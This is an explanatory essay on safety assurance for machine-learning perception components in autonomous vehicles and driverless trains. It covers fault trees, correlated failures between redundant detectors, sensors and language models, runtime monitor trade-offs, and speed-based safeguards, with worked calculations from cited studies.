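*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tries to connect a HAZOP to an error rate. Its main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment and then docks. Like the vehicle in the HILLS study, it detects objects with a YOLO network.

They first list properties the mission must preserve, such as avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance from the equipment. They then use HAZOP to examine the data flowing from the object detector to the path planner. For the deviation "wrong value", the cause is misclassification, and the consequences include erratic navigation, an unsafe distance and a collision. The mitigations include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping the maximum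 safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain.

A deviation can have several causes and several consequences, so the row does not convert directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore take one cause and one consequence at a time and write out the events between them. Each chain becomes a path through the tree, with misclassification at the bottom as a basic event and the loss of a safe distance at the top. Logic gates combine the misclassification with other failures. If several independent events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is approximately correct when they are small. The analyst can also work backwards from a tolerable probability at the top to a target for the classifier. If the classifier misses the target, its developers retrain and reassess it.

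This approach sensibly lists the misclassification in the causes column and uses its rate as the probability of a basic event in the fault tree. However, the printed tree contains no probabilities, so readers can't tell from it how often the vehicle would come too close. To set the target for the top event, Dong and colleagues suggest using the performance of human divers or remote operators, but admit that there may be little historical data on it.

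They put more work into the number at the bottom. They define it as the error rate under the operational profile, but they estimate it by testing the neighbourhood of each input as well as the input itself. They divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer:

error rate = Σ (probability that an input falls in cell i) × (error rate within cell i)

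They estimate the first factor from how densely the collected data fill that region. For the second, they generate random inputs within the cell and count the wrong answers. The space of camera images has far too many cells for this, so they compress the vehicle's images to eight numbers each to estimate the density, and test a sample of cells around real images.

The method rests on seven assumptions. Dong and colleagues discuss all of them openly, and most of the second column comes from that discussion.

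| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct answers are a minimum distance apart, and the data suffice to estimate it | The data are noisy or sparse |
| The data represent the operational profile | Developers often balance their data between categories |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct answer | The estimated minimum distance is too large |
| The model beats random guessing in every cell | There are regions where it is almost always wrong |
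| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Natural changes, such as lighting, follow another pattern |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | This is hard to justify and mainly keeps the mathematics manageable |
| For images, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty | The estimates within the cells are unreliable |

The fourth assumption matters most for the ten-frame problem. Many cells contain no labelled data, so the basic version of the method decides the correct answer by a vote among the model's own outputs. If the detector misses a certain kind of pedestrian throughout such a cell, the vote labels the cell "no pedestrian" and its estimated error rate is zero. In the version for images, every sampled cell surrounds a collected image, so kinds of scene missing from the data get no weight.

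Dong and colleagues demonstrate the basic version on a challenge from Siemens Mobility that closely resembles the one Braband and Schäbe posed, with points in a square that belong to two classes. They divide the square into 62,500 cells and estimate an error rate of 0.49%, while the model's ordinary test error was 1.8%. If the test points came from the same profile, both figures estimate the same quantity, and a small test set or the voting rule could explain why they differ by a factor of almost four. On a denser dataset the two figures were closer, at 0.52% and 0.79%.

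The upper bound in the challenge is hard to accept as well. At 97.5% confidence, it also rounds to 0.49%, which agrees with the method's formula only if the published variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

The study's estimates for the underwater vehicle are for single images. Its definition of the error rate treats successive inputs as independent, and it leaves the detector's timing, localisation and tracking to future work. Even a perfect estimate would therefore not include L, the chance that a mistake lasts long enough to bring the vehicle too close to a pipe. Retraining to reach a target can also make a detector worse. Training on deliberately altered images made the underwater vehicle's detector more reliable, but on a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, such training reduced average precision from 0.98 to about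 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that this kind of loss can make the detector less reliable overall.

### Six perceptors on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) estimates the hourly rate of hazardous events for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h on open track with no driver or other staff on board. The hazard is that the obstacle detector reports a clear track when something is on it. The paper sets the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3, because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

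The basic unit of the design is a module with two channels. Each channel has its own camera, processor, power supply and perceptor, the program that interprets the image. One perceptor is a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, although two differently trained networks could be used instead. A voter in each module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The complete system has three such modules and a second voter, which brakes the train as soon as the modules' outputs differ. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six perceptors miss it, or if other equipment fails in a way that prevents detection.

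The fault tree for one module has two main branches. In the first, the channels contradict each other and a momentary hardware fault makes the voter handle the contradiction wrongly. In the second, both channels fail together through their cameras or perceptors. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that ordinary software and hardware contain no remaining design errors, because engineers would develop them to SIL 4, but they don't assume this about the perceptors.

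They then turn the module into a continuous-time Markov chain, a model that moves between states at specified rates. For example, in one state a camera has delivered an image with an obstacle, and in a later one a perceptor has missed it. A model-checking program calculates the probability of ending in any state where an obstacle is present but the module neither reports it nor raises an error. The two perceptors' miss probabilities stay in the result as variables, so engineers can substitute reliable values once they have them. In the examples, sensor and voter faults have little effect on the probability, which is close to the product of the two miss probabilities.

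Published results at the time suggested that neither kind of perceptor would achieve an error rate below 2%. Gleirscher and colleagues work through an example with 4%, and assume that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One perceptor misses | Assumed | 0.04 |
| Both perceptors in a module miss | 0.04² | 0.0016 |
| Hazard rate with one module | 2/24 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
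| All three modules miss | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazard rate with three modules | 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The paper gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single module. Its own factors multiply to about twice that, but both values are hundreds of times higher than the limit. With three modules, the rate is almost 300 times lower than the limit. In the chain, F is two per day, L is the chance that all six perceptors miss, and N is 1 because nothing else can prevent the hazardous event.

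The calculation counts each obstacle as a single demand, so it is cautious in one respect: it ignores the perceptors' further chances to detect the obstacle as the train gets closer. It also assumes that the train can stop whenever the perceptors disagree. If each perceptor independently raised a false alarm on 1% of demands with a clear track, the train would brake on about 6% of those demands. A freight train can perhaps tolerate some unnecessary braking, but a car in traffic cannot.

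The result would fail if a few obstacles were invisible to every perceptor. At two obstacles a day, one train would take about 1,400 years to meet a million obstacles, and the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows about 1.2 of them to go undetected. So if two obstacles in a million were of a kind that all six perceptors miss, the system would exceed its limit even if it detected all the others.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for independence within a module. For each test image, a program identifies the pixels that were essential to each perceptor's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The test could reveal two perceptors that work similarly, but two perceptors could rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey tarpaulin on grey ballast. A weakness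 that affects two obstacles in a million would also barely affect the test result. The argument for independence between the three modules is based on their different training and software.

Fog, snow and sandstorms can blind all the cameras at once. In that case, the design relies on the cameras to detect that their images contain no shapes or only noise, and then to stop the train.

### Groups of images instead of single images

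Estimating very small error rates by counting errors on random images takes too many images. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10¹³ images for an error probability of 10⁻¹². They instead divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into groups. Two images belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing along the way.

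The developers then draw random obstacle images until they have at least one from every group. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after the task of completing a set of cards bought one at a time. The expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

where pᵢ is the probability that an image belongs to group i. With 100 equally common groups, it takes 519 draws on average. The important question is whether there is another group, made up of obstacles that the network misses. To answer it, the developers assume a hidden group with some probability p_u, calculate how many images they would need to find it, and conclude that it does not exist if none turns up.

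This last step brings back the original testing burden. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one image from a group with probability p_u, the developers need about 3/p_u images, no matter how they have sorted the others. For a hidden group of 1.2 obstacles in a million, that is 2.5 million independent images. Testing the whole system against its limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires the same number, since it takes 30 million failure-free hours with two obstacles in every 24 hours. Sorting the images does not make a rare unknown weakness easier to find, though it may still help developers see what they have covered.

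In a longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) of the Bremen group extend the work by also defining groups in which the network misses every obstacle. They estimate the probability of a miss and add p_u to it, on the cautious assumption that any undiscovered group consists entirely of misses. This is better than concluding that there are no more groups, because it keeps the remaining doubt in the calculation. They keep the six-perceptor design and the claim that this design is already certifiable for low-speed freight trains. They consider a trustworthy safety case for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now, since existing obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

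Gleirscher and colleagues explain that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. They treat a network's misses as systematic failures, so the standard does not cover multiplying the miss probabilities. For certification, they rely instead on ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products that lets a safety case include systematic failures.

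### Which frequency is tolerable?

A hazard rate has to be compared with a limit, but existing analyses partly disagree on the limit for driverless trains, according to *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025). One set of objectives for automated driving functions ranges from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The German project safe.trAIn, which studied a driverless regional train, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate.

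These choices require very different amounts of work. At two obstacles a day, a 1% failure probability permits about seven undetected obstacles per train each year, roughly 8,000 times the rate in the freight train study. One two-channel module with a miss probability of 0.0016 would be well within the 1% limit. Developers could support the claim that it meets this limit with about 300 failure-free encounters instead of 2.5 million.

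Comparing the system with a human driver does not establish a clear target error rate either. Thomas and Conrad describe a simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours, which would lead to comparatively strict targets. They also cite a study that found drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. That figure covers both detecting the obstacle and reacting in time, so it is not a miss rate for human vision, and even a perfect detector could not prevent every collision.

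The looser target would not remove the doubt about rare obstacles. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that safe.trAIn could not demonstrate sufficient protection against unreliability in corner cases, rare situations at the edge of what the train is supposed to handle. The project also could not show that the gap between synthetic and real images was harmless. Three hundred encounters would probably include few corner cases, and if the developers generated them all on a computer, that gap would affect every encounter.

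## Do safeguards still work against statistical errors?

A miss by the pedestrian detector leads to a collision only if nothing else prevents it, and the safeguards column of the HAZOP table lists the measures that might. At T2, engineers could have chosen a safeguard for each known cause, such as a second valve in case the first failed. Many of the detector's misses have no known cause, so engineers have to find out which safeguards work even when the cause is unknown.

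| Where it acts | Safeguard | What engineers need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Correct the labels; add unlit scenes to the training data | The flaw that leads to the misses |
| Output | Plausibility check | Which outputs are impossible |
| Output | Second sensor | How often it misses the people that the camera misses |
| Output | Monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs | Whether misses are more common in unfamiliar frames |
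| Consequence | Lower speed | How quickly the car can stop |
| Consequence | Human takeover | Whether the driver is attentive and has enough time |

Measures taken during development depend most on knowing the cause of an error. Developers can always collect more images of every kind and hope that the miss rate falls, but to target particular misses they have to know what the detector is bad at. In the earlier example, they could explain only 95 of the 200 misses.

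A safeguard on the output can work without identifying the cause of an error, but it needs a sign that something is wrong. For instance, a pedestrian ten metres ahead can't vanish within a twentieth of a second, so the software can keep that person on its list for a few frames after the detector loses them. This works whether glare or a wrong label caused the miss, but it doesn't help someone the detector never finds.

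Safeguards that limit the harm from an error require the least knowledge of the detector, provided that they don't depend on its output. Driving slowly protects pedestrians whether or not they are detected, but leaving more room around detected pedestrians doesn't protect the ones the detector misses.

### When can failure rates be multiplied?

Suppose the manufacturer adds a second camera with its own detector, which also misses 2% of the frames that contain a pedestrian. The car brakes if either detector reports someone, so it misses a pedestrian only when both detectors miss them. If their errors are independent, this happens in 2% × 2% = 0.04% of those frames.

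Independence means that the second detector misses 2% of frames whether or not the first has missed. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) depends on this condition when it multiplies failure probabilities. If the condition doesn't hold, the calculation needs another term:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the detectors are independent, and 1 if they always miss the same frames. With a correlation of 0.3:

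0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.0196 = 0.0063

The detectors then miss together in about 0.63% of frames, some sixteen times as often as the simple product suggests.

| Correlation | Both miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 6× |
| 0.3 | 0.63% | 16× |
| 0.6 | 1.2% | 30× |
| 1 | 2% | 50× |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second detector still helps, reducing misses from 2% to 0.63%. That is a factor of about three, whereas independent detectors would give a factor of fifty. Making both detectors more accurate barely improves the factor of three. If each missed only one frame in 10,000, the second would still catch only about 70% of the first one's misses at the same correlation, and multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate the rate at which both miss by a factor of about 3,000.

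A correlation of this size is plausible. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time. Under the measured correlation, which works out to about 0.3, both fail in 1.67% of cases, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. The same correlation helps when a single failure ruins the task, because overlapping failures spoil fewer tasks. The chance that at least one step fails is 8.3%, compared with 9.75% under independence.

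Two detectors can be correlated without sharing any parts. Suppose that both have the first detector's miss rates for day, dusk and night, and that their misses are independent within each condition. For the summer commuters' mix of frames:

0.7 × 0.005² + 0.2 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.125² = 0.0017

This is four times the 0.04% estimated from the average rates, only because both detectors perform worse at night. Splitting the night frames into lit and unlit streets raises the result to 0.30%, or seven times that estimate.

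An analyst can still multiply the two failure rates if the second is the rate at which the second detector fails when the first has failed. With a correlation of 0.3, that rate is 31%, and 0.02 × 0.31 again gives about 0.6%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tried to use independent failures long before they used learned components. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. The method assumes that independently written programs will fail independently.

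*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this assumption. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, working from the same specification and under instructions not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

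Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 127 such cases, based on the published failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

One pair of programs shows how little correlation this takes. In a million cases, program 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times and program 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on the same case about twice. They did so 325 times, about 150 times the expected number, although the correlation between their failures was only about 0.22.

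The students had made some of the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees or the angle at an outer point is zero, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong. The two detectors that both perform poorly at night are a similar case.

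The experiment was limited to one small task, and most of the students had less than a year's work experience in programming. However, the most experienced real-time programmer's program also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The original paper concludes that several versions together may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence predicts, but it doesn't claim that the method never works.

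Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems require. The 3/L rule for failure-free tests shows why. Suppose two layers each fail once in 10,000 demands, and engineers want to show that they fail together at most once in 100 million. The engineers need about 300 million demands without a joint failure, the same number they would need if they tested the two layers as a single system.

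### Do learned models fail together?

Learned models have more ways to share errors than programs by different students, because their developers often use the same data. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tried to make image classifiers as different as possible by separating their training data, architectures and starting weights. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. At that correlation, a second detector with a 2% miss rate would catch only about 40% of what the first one missed.

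Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the average correlation to zero by rewarding the networks for failing on different images, but this made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the object reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to get the full benefit of independence. These were preliminary experiments on small academic image collections, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a car.

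In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, direct evidence of safer-than-human driving would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Using two independent subsystems could reduce this to about 52 million.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran five object detectors on 2,000 images of street scenes recorded in a driving simulator. They counted both missed objects and false reports as errors. In an average image, the first detector was wrong on 19.4% of the objects, the first and a second were both wrong on 9.6%, and all five were wrong on 4.4%.

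Different detectors therefore compensate for some of one another's errors, but less well than independent ones would. If each of the five were wrong about 19.4% of objects independently, all of them would be wrong about only 0.03%. The 4.4% figure also slightly understates the shared errors, because each nonexistent object that a new detector reports increases the total number of objects and so lowers the percentage. Using the same detector with five cameras in slightly different positions was less effective and left 9.7% shared errors.

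Different language models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies.

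This measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong on the same question. That frequency matters for a safeguard that compares their answers, because two identical wrong answers raise no alarm. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one. Weaker models may explain part of the shortfall, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

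*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 predictions by three leading models from different companies. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Engineers can reduce the overlap between components' failures by using different models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that this lowered the association between failures in all six comparisons, but that also using different vendors had no consistent additional effect. For components that share a model, the paper measured an association of 0.92 and advises engineers not to multiply the components' reliabilities.

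### Do different sensors fail together?

A second kind of sensor should help more than a second network, because darkness that hides a pedestrian from a camera doesn't affect a radar. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that different sensors fail independently in isolated conditions, such as low sun blinding a camera, but this assumption is likely to fail when software delays or corrupts the data before the car combines it, or when the sensors are misaligned, even though a misaligned sensor can appear healthy.

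Other conditions affect two sensors directly. In simulations reported in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), strong light disturbed both the camera and the LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and safety violations became much more frequent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that radar and LiDAR may both miss a stationary object, because the algorithms sometimes have trouble separating it from the background.

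Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often a camera and a LiDAR miss the same objects. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The camera missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the LiDAR missed 50.8%. If these misses were independent, both sensors would have missed 29.4% of pedestrians. Both missed 37.1%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.31.

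These miss rates are very high, partly because the labels include many distant and partly hidden objects. The next table therefore groups all objects by distance. Its values come from simple arithmetic on the published shares, except for the joint misses in the fifth column.

| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both, if independent | Both, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
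| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

The correlation is lowest close to the car, where a miss is most dangerous. But it doesn't disappear there, and even a correlation of 0.16 would make joint misses almost nine times as common as independence predicts if each sensor missed 2% of objects. Nobody knows whether the correlation would stay the same for such good detectors. Cao and colleagues also had no measure of light or weather for individual objects, so their results can't show how much of the correlation comes from either.

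The second sensor was still valuable, since the LiDAR detected more than a third of the pedestrians that the camera missed. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) reports better results for a tracker that combines radar and camera, which missed only about 0.25% to 0.30% of objects even though the radar alone missed many. But a false detection by the radar produced a phantom person in the combined result, so a second sensor can add false alarms even when it reduces misses.

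Engineers can't calculate the correlation between two sensors' errors by testing each sensor separately. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) shows that two sensors can have very similar errors and be independent, or have very different errors and be strongly linked. Engineers therefore have to record both sensors at the same time and compare their errors case by case. This is worth doing even if the sensors turn out to be slightly dependent, because test drives can still be a feasible way to assess the reliability of a multi-sensor system when the dependence between errors is weak (Berk et al., 2017).

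### The monitor's own errors

A monitor is a separate program designed to flag when the detector is likely to be wrong. The monitor can also make errors, either a false negative, where it raises no alarm although the detector is failing, or a false positive, where it raises an alarm although the detector is working.

Suppose a monitor scores each encounter with a pedestrian by how unfamiliar the images are, and the car stops if the score exceeds a threshold. In 100 out of 10,000 encounters, the car's pedestrian detector fails for dangerously long. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for these failures and on 0 for the other 9,900.

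| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 225 |
| 3 | 16 | 84 | 13 |

At a threshold of 2, the monitor catches half of the failures, and 225 of the car's 275 stops are needless. Lowering the threshold to 1 catches another 34 failures but adds 1,346 needless stops. Catching more failures with fewer needless stops requires a score that separates the two curves further, because no change of threshold can do both.

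In a LOPA, the monitor with a threshold of 2 has a probability of failure on demand of 0.5. To reach 0.1, engineers would have to lower the threshold to about 0.72, and the car would then stop needlessly in 24% of encounters. The example also understates needless stops, because a real monitor would run on empty roads too and could stop the car there.

Improving the detector makes the monitor's alarms less credible. If the detector failed in only one encounter in 10,000, the monitor with a threshold of 2 would catch 50 failures in a million encounters and cause about 22,700 needless stops. A driver who received these alarms instead of an automatic stop would soon learn that they are almost always wrong. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that people who get too many prompts become complacent and dismiss them without looking. Human takeover is therefore a weak safeguard if it depends on such a monitor.

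The same trade-off appears in measured results. Comparing two detectors is a simple form of monitoring in which the car treats any disagreement as an alarm. The figures below come from Nagao and Machida and are shares of all the objects that were present or that a detector reported, averaged over the images.

| Detectors | Both right | Disagree, so an alarm | Both wrong, so no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
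| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 75% | 9% | 16% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| FCOS and SSD | 68% | 25% | 7% |

The two YOLO detectors are closely related and rarely disagree, but both are wrong about 16% of objects without any warning. FCOS and SSD make less than half as many such errors, but they disagree about a quarter of all objects. A car could not stop for every disagreement, so it would still need a rule for deciding which detector to trust.

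Cao and colleagues trained a program to predict which sensors would detect an object. For objects that both sensors missed, it had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean it identified all of them without a false alarm. But it used the labelled category and size of each object, which aren't available for an object the car hasn't detected. They also made a simpler map of sensor reliability from distance, direction and the density of laser points, which a car can calculate while driving. Adding this map to four existing detectors improved their mean average precision by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

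Monitors that check a detector's reports can also accept false ones, and they cannot recover objects the detector missed. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) used disagreement among several copies of a LiDAR detector to decide which reported cars to accept. One threshold still accepted 1,536 reports in places where the labels showed no car, although some of these may have been real cars that nobody had labelled. On a second dataset, the copies together missed more than half of the labelled cars.

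A monitor for unfamiliar inputs could help with some of these misses because it doesn't need a report. For example, developers can set it to flag dark or blurry images and let the car slow down. But it won't raise a flag if the detector misses someone in an ordinary street scene, and many of the misses without a known cause may be like this.

### Safeguards that need no explanation

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to apply its brakes after the first detection and then slows at 7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

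d = 0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 7)

where v is the speed in metres per second. Whatever remains of the 25 metres is the distance the car can travel before it has to detect the pedestrian.

| | 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 20.7 m | 9.1 m |
| Distance to spare | 4.3 m | 15.9 m |
| Missed frames the car can afford, at 20 per second | 6 | 38 |

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h lets the car tolerate six times as many missed frames in a row, whether the misses come from a dark coat, a wrong label or no identifiable cause. Engineers can write the requirement before anyone trains a network, and test it on a closed track by switching off the detector for 38 frames as the car approaches a dummy. Retraining the detector may change which people it misses, but it doesn't change the stopping distance.

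*Planning for Mistakes* recommends this kind of design for learned components in general. It treats a model's failure as a basic event in a fault tree, without breaking it down into causes, and looks for other events that would also have to happen before anyone gets hurt. Its example is a driverless train with a camera that checks whether someone is standing in the doorway. If the model misses a passenger, pressure sensors in the door can still keep the door from trapping them. Engineers can test the sensors by putting an object in the door, without needing to find out why the model missed the passenger.

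Such a safeguard has to remain separate from the model. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) builds on an existing design in which a safety layer guarantees that the vehicle does nothing unsafe when only the learned obstacle detector fails. The guarantee assumes that the safety layer itself is reliable. The newer design also gives this layer lane information from the learned part of the system, so that it can distinguish an obstacle in the car's own lane from one in the next. Because this information can be wrong, engineers can no longer assume that the layer is free of faults. The paper proves that the guarantee still holds under an independence condition, which engineers have to justify for their own vehicle.

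Lower speeds make journeys longer, and a manufacturer can't limit every car to 30 km/h. It could apply the limit only on unlit streets, but it would then need to know that darkness causes misses, and the car would have to recognise an unlit street. If the detector never finds 1% of pedestrians, the automatic brakes won't stop for them at any speed. At 30 km/h, however, the driver and the pedestrian have 3 seconds to react before the car covers the 25 metres, instead of 1.8 seconds at 50 km/h, and a car that doesn't slow down hits the pedestrian with 36% of the energy it would have at 50 km/h.
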